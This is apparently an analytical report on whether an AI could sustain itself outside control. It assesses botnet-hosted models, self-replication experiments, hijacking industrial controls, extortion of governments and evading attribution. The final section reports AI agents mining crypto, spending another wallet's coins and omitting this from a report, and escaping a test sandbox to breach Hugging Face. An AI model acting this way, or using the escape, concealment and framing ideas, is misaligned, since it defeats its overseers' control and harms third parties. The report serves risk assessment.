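Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) gives a typical home upload speed of 60 megabits per second. Assume a delay of 30 milliseconds between homes in the same region, about 33 kilobytes of data per token and a memory speed of 300 GB per second. The calculation becomes

167 × (30 + 4.4 + 20 milliseconds) ≈ 9 seconds.

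A data-centre server with eight Nvidia H200 chips has 1,128 GB of memory, enough to hold the whole model. The chips read their shares of the weights at the same time and exchange results over very fast connections.

| | 167 homes in one region | 167 homes on several continents (100 ms per link) | One server with eight H200s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Link delays | 5.0 seconds | 16.7 seconds | about 4 milliseconds |
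| Uploading data | 0.7 seconds | 0.7 seconds | included above |
| Reading weights | 3.3 seconds | 3.3 seconds | 26 milliseconds |
| **Time per token** | **about 9 seconds** | **about 21 seconds** | **about 30 milliseconds** |
| Time to write 100,000 tokens | 10 days | 24 days | 50 minutes |

The server is about 300 times faster than the homes in one region. Better software would narrow the gap somewhat. Many large models use only some of their weights for each token. If this one used a tenth, the GPUs would spend 0.3 seconds reading weights instead of 3.3, but the total would still be about 6 seconds because the link delays wouldn't change. A small model could also predict several tokens ahead for the large one to check together, which might make the chain two or three times faster.

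The estimate also assumes that nobody switches off a computer. If each GPU has a 1% chance of going offline in any hour, the chance that all 167 stay connected for an hour is 0.99¹⁶⁷, or 19%. The thief would need spare machines already holding the right weights. The chain would also have to redo some work, because the lost GPU held part of the AI's working memory for each conversation.

#### Batching

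While a GPU waits for its next piece of work, it can process tokens from other conversations, which is called batching. If the chain handled 1,000 conversations at once and each received a token about every 10 seconds, the chain would produce around 100 tokens per second in total. Upload speed limits the chain to about 230 tokens per second, but memory would probably run out first, because 1,000 conversations would have only 2 MB each on every GPU.

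Batching increases the total output, but each conversation still gets a new token only about every 10 seconds, because a model can't work out the next token until it has the last one. An AI could still use the botnet for some jobs that aren't urgent, such as searching thousands of programs for flaws in parallel and collecting the results weeks later. But the AI would be much too slow to direct a break-in while the victim's security staff were responding.

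The data-centre server can also batch conversations. With 50 at once, it would generate nearly 1,700 tokens per second, about 17 times as many as the 167 home GPUs would with 1,000 conversations. Each conversation would still get a token every 30 milliseconds.

### Training over the internet

Training a model over home connections is harder still, because the machines have to exchange updates to the model's weights. In the simplest method, each machine processes some data, then they all share and combine their updates. Epoch AI estimates that with upload speeds of 60 megabits per second, one round of sharing would take about eight days for a model with 671 billion parameters. Training would need roughly 235,000 rounds, which would take about 5,000 years.

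Researchers have made distributed training far more practical by letting machines work alone for longer and by compressing the data they send. With a method called DiLoCo, each group of machines can take up to 500 training steps between exchanges with only a small loss in quality. The loss grows with the number of groups, and going from one group to eight is about equivalent to losing a third of the computing power. A naive extrapolation suggests that 10,000 groups would need six times as much computing as a single data centre to get the same result.

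By December 2025, the largest training runs over the internet had used about a thousandth of the computing used to train the largest models, such as xAI's Grok 4. But their computing had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with a recent 5-fold a year for frontier training. Epoch AI thinks frontier-scale training over the internet is probably technically feasible, but doubts that these projects will gather enough computing power this decade.

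One way to estimate how large botnets could grow is to look at other networks of computers with many owners. Volunteers for folding@home lent their computers to simulate proteins, and at the project's peak, the same computing power could have trained a model on the scale of GPT-4 in 100 days. Bitcoin's mining network cost about $30 billion to build, and a similar investment in AI hardware would be enough for a frontier training run. But folding@home's volunteers chose to take part and bitcoin miners earn money for keeping their machines running, whereas a botnet uses computers without their owners' consent.

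Epoch AI considers unreliable machines and untrustworthy participants solvable engineering problems. That is reasonable for a volunteer project, where people choose to install the software and most of them leave at different times. In a botnet, owners may need their graphics cards back the same day, and a successful takedown could disconnect every machine at once. Security researchers could also let the botnet infect one of their own computers, then copy the part of the model it receives or send back false updates. Training methods that cope with a few missing machines might not cope with a mass disconnection or sabotage.

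### Models that fit on one device

A model small enough for one computer avoids nearly all of these delays and keeps working when other infected machines disappear. Small models have improved quickly. *Small models, big threats* (Puri, 2026) analysed test results for more than 5,000 freely available models and found that the size needed to reach an average score of 35% had fallen about tenfold in a year.

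If the one-terabyte model shrank at the same rate, it would be 100 GB after a year and 10 GB after two. The 100 GB version would need 17 home GPUs and take a little under a second per token. The 10 GB version would fit on one good gaming card. This is a big extrapolation, because the best model on the list scored only 52% and nobody has shown that expert hacking ability can be compressed at the same rate. Puri also warns that developers may have tuned models to do well on these tests.

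Puri then estimated the computing power needed for fake social-media campaigns, phishing, voice-cloning fraud and deepfakes, using models with fewer than 30 billion parameters. Ten of Nvidia's older V100 chips would be enough for any of these campaigns. At the eBay prices he found, the whole system would cost thousands of dollars. Someone who only wants to commit fraud may therefore not need to hijack computing power.

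#### The self-replication study of May 2026

*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an AI could break into a server and set up a working copy of a model there without human help. Qwen3.6-27B, which has 27 billion parameters and is free to download, succeeded in 33% of the attempts it didn't refuse. It ran on a single A100, a data-centre chip with 80 GB of memory. A larger Qwen model needed two H100s and succeeded in 19%.

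Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 81% of its attempts, compared with 6% for Opus 4, which Anthropic released nine months earlier. The Claude models had no access to their own weights, so they copied the larger Qwen model instead.

In another test, Qwen3.6-27B started on a machine in Canada and copied itself to servers in the United States, Finland and India, with each copy attacking the next server. The chain took 2 hours and 41 minutes, and the researchers stopped it after the third copy.

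The researchers had deliberately made the servers easy to break into, given them no further defences, and put a suitable chip in every server on the route. On the real internet, an AI would have to find machines with such chips among millions of routers and TV boxes. These chip-equipped machines are expensive, and their owners have good reason to notice when someone else is using them. Storing the 27-billion-parameter model less precisely could shrink it from about 54 GB to 14 GB, small enough to fit on some gaming cards, but would probably make it less capable.

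A forum post from 2026, *Adaptive Agentic Worms Are Here*, describes an experiment with even smaller needs. AI agents running on small local models spread to a little over 60% of a test network in seven days. An agent on a machine that couldn't run the model used the one on the machine it had come from, so weak devices could still be useful. One reader pointed out that the researchers had planted a weakness in almost every machine in the test. According to the post, the agents also used so much computing power and network traffic that owners should be able to notice them. Agents that used less would be harder to spot but would spread more slowly.

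Some agents could move to another device without moving a model. *Personality Self-Replicators* considers agents built with OpenClaw, a program that lets a language model carry out tasks on a computer. The files that give such an agent its goals and character take up about 50 kilobytes, so almost any hijacked device could store them. The agent would still need access to a model, perhaps through a stolen API key.

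### The dispute over scattered hardware

In May 2024, Charbel-Raphaël Segerie's *We might be dropping the ball on autonomous replication* started an argument about whether an AI could survive this way. Segerie, then at a French AI safety centre, argued that an AI able to copy itself, cover its own costs and avoid detection would be practically impossible to remove. It could lie dormant on home computers while providers wiped their data centres, and one surviving copy would be enough for it to spread again. He gave a 60% chance that such an AI would set off an irreversible process and a gradual loss of control, though he didn't expect the first versions to kill everyone.

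One reader replied that these AIs would live on the fringes of society and constantly have to fight off people's attempts to find them. To stay relevant, they would also have to improve as fast as the leading AI companies while having far less computing power. The reader thought a superintelligence could manage this, but an AI of roughly human ability probably couldn't. Another reader answered that an AI good at hacking might take over more than 90% of the internet and so have more computing power than the companies.

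The record of botnets since then supports Segerie's view on survival. Sality lasted 23 years and SocksEscort about 16 without a strong AI to maintain them. His economic test has also become easier to pass. He imagined a GPU that cost $1 an hour and asked whether an AI could earn that much without help. An H100 costs more than that to rent, but Qwen3.6-27B needs only one chip of that class, and an AI on hijacked hardware wouldn't have to pay rent.

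The claim about 90% of the internet wrongly equates the number of devices with their computing power. A generous assumption is that 1% of a three-million-device botnet would be gaming PCs, each with a twentieth of an H100's peak performance. Those 30,000 PCs would equal 1,500 H100s, about 0.1% of the projected capacity of Colossus 2. They could run about 180 copies of the one-terabyte model, each producing one token every 9 seconds. By Epoch AI's count, the world's AI chips were equivalent to 15.7 million H100s at the end of 2025. An AI would have to break into data centres to get a large share of those chips.

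Scattered data-centre servers would suit a large model much better than scattered home computers. Two servers with eight H100s each could hold the one-terabyte model. If they were in different cities, with a delay of 30 milliseconds each way, the model would take about a tenth of a second per token. An AI that had hijacked a few dozen such servers could run at a usable speed even if no two were in the same building. It would have to hide its presence on far fewer machines than in a botnet, but each would belong to someone who was paying for it and might notice the intrusion.

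## Does breaking into industrial control systems give control of infrastructure?

So far, intruders have only stopped or damaged industrial equipment. No one is known to have broken into a plant's controls and then run the plant for their own benefit. An AI spread across hijacked servers might try to do this with a power station, waterworks or factory, to avoid relying on people to make and move things for it.

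### Four levels of control

A headline that says hackers "control" a waterworks could mean any of these:

| Level | What the intruder can do at a town's waterworks |
|---|---|
| Office access | Read email, bills and staff files, but not move a valve |
| Control access | See the plant's readings and send commands to its controllers |
| A chosen physical effect | Make the plant do one particular thing, such as empty a water tower |
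| Sustained operation | Run the plant for the intruder's own purposes for weeks or months, without the staff taking it back |

Volt Typhoon, a hacking group that US agencies tie to the Chinese state, has mostly stayed in office networks. The agencies said in February 2024 that the group had kept its access to some American infrastructure operators for at least five years, and judged that it was preparing to disrupt them in a crisis or war. Few thieves keep what they steal for that long. The group probably kept its access partly because it took no money, ran up no bills and stopped no machines, which gave the victims little reason to look for it.

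Stuxnet, a computer worm discovered in 2010, went much further. It reached the controllers of Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz, which had no internet connection, and made the centrifuges spin at damaging speeds while operators saw normal readings. Iran removed about 1,000 of its roughly 9,000 centrifuges. The United States and Israel, which most experts believe were responsible, reportedly tested the worm on centrifuges of the same type. The sabotage lasted months, which shows that an intruder can influence a plant for a long time. But Stuxnet's makers only wanted the centrifuges to fail. They got no uranium out of Natanz, and Iran kept enriching it.

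In December 2015, hackers cut power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine, which blamed Russia. They had spent months in the office networks of three electricity distributors before taking over the operators' screens and opening circuit breakers. Crews drove to the substations and closed the breakers by hand, and everyone had power again within about six hours. A year later, hackers used automated malware on a substation near Kyiv to cut about a fifth of the capital's power for roughly an hour. Analysts later concluded that the hackers had also tried to disable protective equipment, which might have caused lasting damage, but had made mistakes.

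### The Iran-linked attacks of 2026

Since at least March 2026, an Iran-linked group has been interfering with programmable logic controllers in the United States. These are the small computers that operate a plant's valves and breakers. Seven American agencies describe the campaign in the FBI's *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (2026). The group looked for poorly protected controllers that anyone could reach over the internet, and connected to them with the manufacturers' software. Its victims included local governments, waterworks and energy companies.

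The group changed the programs on some controllers and falsified the readings on operators' screens. At one site, the altered program kept the process running but overrode the instructions that held it within safe limits. The group also disabled alarms and automatic shutdowns, so a system could become dangerous without anyone knowing. The group had control access and came close to causing the physical effects it wanted, but the agencies reported disrupted operations and financial losses in only a few cases.

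On 26 and 27 July, somebody attacked more than 30 water systems in Minnesota. State officials had not identified the attacker a few days later (Stengle and Tucker, 2026), but The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.S. spy agencies suspect Iran launched cyberattack on Minnesota water facilities* (2026) reports that US intelligence agencies thought Iran was probably responsible.

Four cities described the effects publicly, according to The Hacker News (2026). Braham's water plant went offline, and the city asked residents to use less water. Plymouth had communication problems at water towers and sewage pumping stations. South St. Paul and Maple Plain kept their services running, although Maple Plain declared a local state of emergency. ASIS International's *OT Experts Call For More Controls* adds that Braham's staff isolated the faulty system, restored a backup and restarted the plant in 90 minutes.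 The city's water tower usually holds enough for two days, so nobody lost their supply.

Center for Infrastructure Security in the Era of AI's *Hackers Target Water Systems in at Least Seven States* lists worse problems in other places, including lost pressure, flooding and boil-water notices, but officials had no evidence that drinking water had become unsafe. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) quotes an email from a man named Davison, who wrote that the hackers had changed passwords to lock operators out, forcing utilities to operate manually for a sustained period.

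In October, hackers tampered with refrigeration controllers at hundreds of French supermarkets, forcing cooling units to heat up to spoil the food. The Hacker News' *Iran-Linked Hackers Escalate Campaign Targeting U.S. and U.K. Water and Energy Systems* (2026) links this attack to the same Iranian group. The attack shows that hackers can choose a physical effect and attempt it at many sites at once, though a supermarket freezer is a much simpler target than a power station.

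| Case | Furthest level | Physical result | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volt Typhoon | Mostly office access | None reported | At least five years |
| Stuxnet | Chosen effect | About 1,000 centrifuges removed | Months |
| Ukraine, 2015 | Chosen effect | 225,000 customers without power | Up to about six hours |
| Ukraine, 2016 | Chosen effect | A fifth of Kyiv's power cut | About an hour |
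| Braham, Minnesota, 2026 | At least control access | Water plant offline | 90 minutes |

Intruders have stayed in industrial control systems longest when staff noticed nothing wrong. The power cuts, by contrast, were obvious within minutes, and repair crews soon set out.

### What stands between access and control

#### Knowing the process

A controller will usually accept any valid command, but an intruder has to know which command will have the desired effect. Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* describes an attack on an Israeli food producer in which the intruder destroyed the refrigeration compressors by flooding them with liquid carbon dioxide. The intruder had to understand refrigeration to know that this would work. Engineers spent most of a week rebuilding the system, partly because the new compressors didn't match the old ones.

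The malware ZionSiphon was written to sabotage Israeli water plants by raising chlorine levels and water pressure, but the code that should do this only adds a block of text to a file. Even that code never runs, because a mistake in the check for the right target makes the malware delete itself first.

A programming error stopped ZionSiphon first, and an AI that is good at coding could have fixed it. Help Net Security therefore goes a little too far in attributing the whole difference between these two cases to knowledge of the process. But the AI would still have needed to know how a particular plant would respond. Two waterworks with the same controllers can have different pumps, tanks and pipes, and the details may exist only in the owner's files or in an engineer's memory.

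#### Safety systems

Many plants have separate safety systems that shut down the process when pressure or temperature gets too high. In 2017, hackers reached the safety controllers of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. Their interference made the controllers shut the plant down, and the investigation that followed revealed the intrusion.

Some protections don't depend on software. A mechanical relief valve opens at a certain pressure, whatever command the controller sends. Many controllers also have a physical switch that blocks remote changes to their programs, and the FBI and its partners told owners to use it. Even a skilled intruder can't turn that switch remotely. Owners have to check the program before using the switch, though, or they could lock in changes an intruder has already made.

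#### Staff on site

Staff who can operate the equipment by hand can often do without the controllers for a while. Plymouth disconnected the compromised devices at two water towers and 14 sewage pumping stations from the mobile phone network and ran the sites manually. Disconnection immediately stops an intruder from sending new commands, but it doesn't remove a malicious program already on the device, so staff also need a clean backup.

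Running a plant by hand is slow and takes a lot of people, and not every plant has enough staff who know how. Defenders do practise keeping infrastructure running while an attacker is already inside the system. SANS, which trains security professionals, describes an annual exercise in Tallinn where military teams learn to do this. Hardly any of the participants are engineers who run such systems for a living, so the exercise may be better evidence of how militaries plan than of how a small waterworks would cope.

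### An AI model at a waterworks in Monterrey

In January 2026, an unidentified attacker broke into the office network of the water and drainage utility in Monterrey, Mexico. It was one of several attacks on Mexican public bodies that winter. The security company Gambit recovered the attacker's files and asked Dragos, which specialises in industrial systems, to help analyse them. Dragos' *AI in the Breach* reports that Anthropic's Claude did most of the technical work, while OpenAI's GPT models processed the data the attacker collected.

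The attacker asked Claude to explore the office network but did not ask it to look for industrial equipment. Claude found a server running gateway software that connects the plant's control equipment to the office network. It worked out what the gateway was for and judged it a valuable target. It then studied the manufacturer's documentation, compiled lists of likely passwords and tried them automatically. None of them worked, and Dragos found no evidence that the attacker got into the control system.

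The attacker therefore had only office access, and good passwords were enough to stop them going further. But Claude helped an attacker who apparently knew nothing about industrial systems by recognising the gateway within hours of getting into the network. Dragos says this usually takes people considerably longer. It found no new industrial techniques in the attack. Dragos argues that owners need monitoring as well as good passwords and firewalls, which may be true, but it sells such monitoring.

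A forecast in *Destructive Cyber Operations and Machine Learning*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, now looks only partly right. The paper argued that using machine learning to model an industrial process would help advanced attackers fail less often, but wouldn't help less sophisticated ones. AI now helps inexperienced attackers find and reach the equipment. TechRadar's *Hackers are using “evolved” capabilities in AI-generated malware* also covers a joint warning by US agencies that attackers were using AI-generated scripts against Siemens controllers, and needed far less expertise and time than before. CSET's forecast could still be right about modelling the process, because neither of these cases shows an AI predicting how a particular plant would behave.

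### The Cooling Tower test

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested whether AI models can attack a simulated industrial network, called Cooling Tower, without human help. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* describes the test as a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. The model starts with access to a small network, has to plan and carry out the rest of the attack, and may use up to 100 million tokens per attempt.

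An early version of Claude Mythos Preview couldn't finish Cooling Tower, AISI's simulated attack on an industrial control system. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* explains that the model got stuck on the ordinary office-network parts of the test, so its failure revealed little about its skill with industrial equipment. A newer version was the first model to finish Cooling Tower, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* GPT-5.5 finished AISI's other simulation, an attack on a company network, but AISI did not report it finishing Cooling Tower.

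With only ten attempts, the newer version's true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 7% to 65%. In July 2026, AISI reported finding cheating in all of its cyber evaluations, so a model may sometimes have finished in a way the designers didn't intend.

The simulation was also easier than a real attack. It had no active defenders or defensive software, and there was no penalty for setting off an alert. AISI says it can't be sure from these tests whether the model could attack well-defended systems. A real plant would have staff who could notice something odd, cut the connection and operate a pump by hand. Cooling Tower can show that a model can get through an undefended industrial network, but not how long it could stay in control.

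### What access is worth to someone seeking power

Attackers can disrupt infrastructure, and extortion can follow. In May 2021, criminals locked office computers at Colonial Pipeline, which carries much of the fuel used on the American east coast. Access to those computers was enough to stop the pipeline, because the company shut it down itself in case the criminals got further. The company paid a ransom of 75 bitcoin, then worth about $4.4 million. A month later, US investigators seized about 64 of the bitcoin.

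Getting useful output from a hijacked plant is much harder. Suppose an intruder controls a power station that produces 100 megawatts and sells its electricity for $50 per megawatt-hour. It earns

100 × 24 × $50 = $120,000 a day,

but the money goes to the owner. To get it, the intruder would have to divert the payments, which is bank fraud and doesn't require control of the station. The electricity goes into the grid, so the intruder can't send it to a particular data centre unless the right cables and contracts exist. The station also needs fuel and maintenance, and the staff who provide them would have to go on working for someone who had taken over their plant.

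Criminals have had more success making small changes to a system that otherwise runs normally. From about 2011 to 2013, drug traffickers used hackers to break into the computers that tracked containers at the port of Antwerp. This let their drivers collect containers with hidden drugs before the legitimate owners arrived. The port handled its other cargo as usual, so the traffickers could keep using it. They had broken into a logistics system, not industrial controls, and they still needed drivers to collect the containers.

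An AI might use an automated laboratory or factory in the same way, by adding a few jobs to the legitimate ones. Bostrom's takeover story includes hijacked laboratories, and this kind of hijacking is more believable than an outright seizure. Someone would still have to supply the materials and collect the results, and the work would have to be small enough for the owner not to notice. It could matter a great deal if the AI needed only one small but important product, but it wouldn't provide an industrial base.

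### Could threats against many sites buy obedience?

An intruder who can't run a power station might still be able to use it for extortion. If they convinced a government that they could shut down or wreck hundreds of plants at once, they could demand money, computing power or political concessions while the owners kept the plants running. The barriers to operating a plant would then matter much less.

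This argument depends on the intruder having access to many sites, and the evidence for that is fairly good. Jacobs, in *Iran-linked hackers are now targeting industrial controllers in US infrastructure*, cites a count of more than 5,200 controllers from a single manufacturer that were reachable over the internet, about three-quarters of them in the United States. Attackers reached more than 30 Minnesota water systems in two days. Warnings don't remove this access quickly. American agencies published theirs in April and updated it on 22 July, and the Minnesota attacks still happened a few days later.

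But easy targets may not be important enough. OPB's *Are hacks of U.S. water facilities a new front* (2026) reports that the US has more than 150,000 water and wastewater systems, so the attack in Minnesota affected about 0.02% of them. Jake Braun, a former White House cyber official, called the attacks "a shot across the bow from Iran". They got the government's attention, but most of the damage cities have described was minor.

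The damage could be much worse if many sites failed together, because they would compete for the same repair crews. If 300 plants each needed a specialist crew for five days and there were 50 crews, the repairs would take

300 × 5 ÷ 50 = 30 days.

A single plant with the same damage would be running again in five. Repairs could take longer if parts are unavailable, since a large power transformer can take more than a year to replace. Computer commands can destroy heavy equipment. In a 2007 test, researchers at Idaho National Laboratory used them to wreck a 27-ton diesel generator. Nobody has shown that an intruder could do this at hundreds of important sites at once, but a government couldn't safely assume it was impossible.

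The victim also has to believe that obeying will help. Let *H* be the harm from the attack, *C* the cost of obeying, *p* the chance of an attack if the victim refuses and *q* the chance if it obeys. If the victim compares only these costs, it should obey only if

*C* < (*p* − *q*) × *H*.

Suppose an attack would cause $10 billion of damage, and the government thinks there is a 50% chance of one if it refuses the intruder's demand and a 30% chance if it obeys. Some risk remains after it obeys because the intruder would still have access and could make another demand. Obeying is then worth at most 20% of $10 billion, or $2 billion. If owners can halve both chances by disconnecting equipment, obeying is worth at most $1 billion. A government that expects its concession to encourage other attackers would offer even less.

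Ransomware gangs persuade victims to pay by building a reputation for restoring files after payment. A new, anonymous AI would have no such reputation. It could give back access at some sites to show good faith, but each site it gave up would weaken its threat.

The success of a threat also depends on what it demands. Thomas Schelling, an economist who studied nuclear strategy, thought it was harder to use threats to make someone act than to stop them from acting. An AI that only wanted people to leave its servers running would be making the easier kind of threat. Iranian-language commentators also made this kind of threat after the supermarket attacks, when they warned of attacks on European infrastructure if European states took part in military action against Iran. It isn't clear whether that warning has influenced any government.

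Demands for money or chips would be harder to enforce. The victims could trace the payments, and they would know which data centre they had handed over. The AI would have to keep up the threat for as long as it needed the data centre, while hundreds of infrastructure owners searched their networks for the intruder. Carrying out the threat would also endanger the AI, since a long power cut could shut down the machines it was running on. It could choose targets far from its own servers, but that might help investigators locate those servers.

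## How quickly are thieves identified, human or machine?

The FBI named North Korea five days after the Bybit theft and two days after the Binance theft. Those were the two largest crypto thefts on record, and investigators already had years of evidence on the group they suspected. Other thieves have gone unidentified for months or years. A strong AI or its controller might have no earlier crimes for investigators to compare with the new one, so these two cases may be a poor guide to how quickly either would be identified.

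### How investigators work out who did it

Attribution works mostly by comparison. Investigators collect details of a new attack and look for earlier attacks that share them.

On a public ledger, investigators can trace coins forwards from a theft and also back to whoever paid for the preparations. TRM compared the Binance theft with the KelpDAO theft in April. In both, according to Hindustan Times, the thieves had prepared well in advance, and small withdrawals from the mixer Tornado Cash had funded an operator's wallet. Qazinform's *New clues emerge in $6.3 billion Binance hack investigation* adds that preparations for the Binance theft, including test transactions, began at least 36 hours beforehand.

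Shared blockchain addresses can mislead investigators. Two thefts may lead to the same address only because the thieves used the same broker. A thief can also send stolen coins to an address already associated with North Korea, because the recipient doesn't have to approve the transfer. Faking a payment *from* such an address is much harder because it requires the private key. Where an attack's funding came from is therefore better evidence of who was responsible than where some of the proceeds went, although that evidence is weaker if the funding passed through a mixer.

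Attackers also reuse malware, servers, accounts and stolen passwords. But other criminals can buy or copy these, and some have planted them to mislead investigators. In February 2018, malware disrupted computers at the Winter Olympics in South Korea. Part of one file matched earlier malware from North Korea's Lazarus Group. About a month later, the security company Kaspersky showed that somebody had forged the match. In 2020, US prosecutors charged Russian military intelligence officers with the attack.

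A hacking group's working habits are easier to copy than its tools. TraderTraitor usually starts by deceiving employees, often several at the same company, according to The Free Press Journal's *Who is TraderTraitor, The North Korean Hacking Unit*. Before the 2024 theft from the Japanese exchange DMM, someone posing as a recruiter on LinkedIn approached an employee of Ginco, a wallet company. The fake job interview at Binance fits this pattern, but anyone who has read about the group could stage one.

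Thieves' habits also change. TRM found that the Binance thieves at first relied on large trades and lending services, while the Bybit thieves had mostly used bridges. Elliptic saw a pattern of human working hours after the Bybit theft, but that pattern had disappeared in the Binance case. An AI has no working day that could help identify it, and it could time its activity to match office hours in Pyongyang to frame North Korea.

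Governments may have informants, intercepted messages or access to a suspect's computers. A thief who doesn't know what a government can see will struggle to fake this evidence, but outsiders can't check it. TRM cited intelligence from outside the blockchain as part of its case against TraderTraitor.

Even a correct attribution may not identify a person. TraderTraitor, for example, began as a US government codename for a cluster of activity. Security companies track the same cluster under names such as Jade Sleet and Slow Pisces, and news reports disagree on whether TraderTraitor is the Lazarus Group or one unit within it.

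#### How much matching clues add

TRM estimated that North Korean hackers were responsible for about 85% of the value stolen in crypto hacks in 2026. That estimate already counts the Binance theft as North Korean, so it isn't independent evidence that North Korea was behind it. TRM's figures imply that North Korea took about $7.4 billion of the $8.7 billion stolen. Without the Binance theft, its share falls to 44%, or about $1.04 billion of $2.35 billion.

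Suppose an investigator starts from that 44%, which is odds of 0.79 to 1. Each clue then multiplies the odds by *r*, the number of times likelier the clue is if North Korea did it than if someone else did:

odds after the clues = starting odds × *r*₁ × *r*₂ × *r*₃.

If three independent clues each have an *r* of 5, the odds rise to about 98 to 1, a probability of 99%. But if an imitator could have copied all three from one published report, they count as a single clue, and the odds are only 3.9 to 1, or 80%. The value of 5 is invented, but the same problem affects real cases. TRM, Chainalysis and Elliptic all linked the Binance theft to North Korea, but they relied partly on the same ledger, so their agreement is weaker evidence than that of three separate investigations.

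### From theft to public accusation

| Theft | Date | FBI names North Korea | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| DMM | May 2024 | 23 December 2024 | about 7 months |
| Bybit | 21 February 2025 | 26 February 2025 | 5 days |
| Binance | 29 October 2026 | 31 October 2026 | 2 days |

Private tracing companies blamed the Lazarus Group for the Bybit theft before the FBI did, according to FXStreet. Help Net Security reports that within a day of the Binance theft, TRM had attributed it to TraderTraitor with high confidence and Chainalysis had called TraderTraitor the likely thief.

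These delays measure the time until the FBI went public, and it may have known earlier. The FBI (2024) issued its DMM statement jointly with a US Defense Department cybercrime centre and Japan's National Police Agency. SecurityWeek's *FBI Blames North Korea for $308M Cryptocurrency Hack* (2024) reports that the American and Japanese agencies had traced the theft together, which may have taken longer. With Bybit and Binance, the FBI had reason to hurry because it wanted exchanges to block the coins. The FBI's *North Korea Responsible for $1.5 Billion Bybit Hack* (2025) lists about 50 addresses for exchanges to watch, although the thieves had already spread the coins over thousands.

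#### The dispute over Binance

The Block pointed out that the FBI's Binance alert didn't disclose the evidence for its conclusion. President Trump cast doubt on the conclusion the same day, telling reporters, "We don't know if it's North Korea," according to Prothom Alo's *FBI says North Korea behind USD 6b crypto theft from Binance* (2026). The article adds that he often speaks proudly of his summits with the North Korean leader, Kim Jong Un, which might have made him reluctant to blame the country.

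The following Tuesday, Kim's sister, Kim Yo Jong, called the accusation "absurd rhetoric" and a political provocation, according to KBC's *North Korea denies being behind record $6.3bn Binance hack*. In 2022, North Korea had responded similarly to a Chainalysis report on crypto theft, according to Yonhap News Agency's *N. Korea denies cyberattack allegations, slams U.S. as 'hacking empire'*. A government that denies every accusation would deny this one whether or not it was guilty, so the denial is very weak evidence either way.

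In the first days after the hack, Binance did not say who was responsible. Its spokesperson said only that the company was working with police to confirm who the criminals were, according to WVPE's *Blockchain intelligence firms link North Korea to $6.3B hack on Binance* (2026).

The attribution is probably right. The FBI and the tracing companies reached the same conclusion, and Binance's later account of a fake job interview fits the group's methods and doesn't depend on the ledger. But the public evidence is circumstantial, and accepting the rest requires trusting the FBI.

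#### Thieves without a record

TRM attributes about 100 crypto thefts since 2017 to North Korea, so analysts have many earlier cases to compare with a new theft. They would have none for a controller's first theft. The Bitfinex arrests came five and a half years after the theft, and the person who broke into Monterrey's water utility is still unidentified, even though investigators have the attacker's files.

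The size of a theft also affects how quickly the thief is identified. Several tracing companies, the FBI, the Secret Service and tax investigators worked on the Binance case within two days. Nobody could mobilise that many people for each of the 207 hacks that TRM counted in the first half of 2026. A controller who stole a few hundred thousand dollars at a time could stay anonymous much longer than one who took billions, unless the thefts had enough in common for analysts to link them.

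### AI systems that took resources unasked

In each of the following cases, an AI took or used something without permission while its developer was training or testing it. No human thief was involved. Investigators had to work out that an AI was responsible and which one it was.

#### ROME's cryptocurrency mining

*Let It Flow* (2025), a technical paper on how researchers built Alibaba's ROME agent, devotes part of one section to the original account of the agent mining cryptocurrency. Early one morning, Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged a burst of suspicious traffic from the team's training servers. Some of it resembled attempts to probe the internal network, and some resembled mining.

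The researchers first treated the security alerts as an ordinary problem, such as a wrong setting or an outside intruder. But the alerts recurred across several training runs. The researchers compared the times of the traffic with their training records and found that it coincided with episodes in which ROME, the agent they were training, was using tools and running code. They found in the logs that ROME had itself started using the team's GPUs for mining and opened a hidden connection to an outside machine, though neither was part of any task it had been given.

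The account omits the logs, the amount of computing power ROME diverted, the number of coins it earned, if any, and who controlled the address that would have received them. The researchers call the behaviour "instrumental side effects" of training, which suggests that ROME took the resources as a means to some goal. However, mining wouldn't have helped with any task they describe. ROME may have been imitating something in its training data or following instructions in a file it had downloaded. The matching times are good evidence that ROME started the mining, but much weaker evidence that it was trying to accumulate money.

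Later retellings added to the story. SC Media's *The ROME Incident*, a commentary by a security company executive, dates the events to March 2026, values the diverted computing at tens of thousands of dollars, and describes ROME as spending from corporate wallets. *Let It Flow* dates from December 2025 and includes none of these details, so they are best ignored.

#### The test tokens

On 26 June 2026, an OpenAI research model from the GPT-5.6 Sol family spent coins from a wallet it had no permission to use, according to The Block's *OpenAI says research model spent another wallet's testnet ETH without authorization* (2026). OpenAI had asked the model to update a trading prototype, which included deploying smart contracts on Sepolia, a test version of Ethereum. Deployment requires small fees in Sepolia's own coins, which have no value outside testing, and OpenAI hadn't given the model any.

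An OpenAI agent searched 362 addresses whose recovery phrases, which are backups for private keys, were public. It found one with enough test Ethereum for its coding task and spent the coins. Tom's Guide's *An OpenAI agent questioned whether stealing crypto was ethical* quotes the reasoning log, in which the agent questioned whether this was ethical and concluded that the coins were worthless and effectively abandoned. Engadget's *An OpenAI research agent 'stole' test Ethereum to finish a coding task* notes that the agent's final report didn't mention that it had used someone else's account.

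OpenAI discovered this on 25 September, 91 days later, although the model's reasoning had been in the log all along. The coins were worthless, so their owner had little reason to complain. Sepolia's public ledger recorded the payment but didn't show that the model had made it, because anyone who knew the public phrase could have done so.

#### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model. Agents running on these models escaped their isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's technical report on the incident concludes that the agents were looking for the answers to their test. The agents took credentials and private code rather than money. They also used a stranger's account on another service to store files, and a customer's machine on a cloud platform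 to launch part of the attack.

The agents compromised Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face announced in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, that an autonomous AI system had carried out the whole attack. The company had worked this out largely with its own AI tools, but it didn't name a culprit. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was safe.

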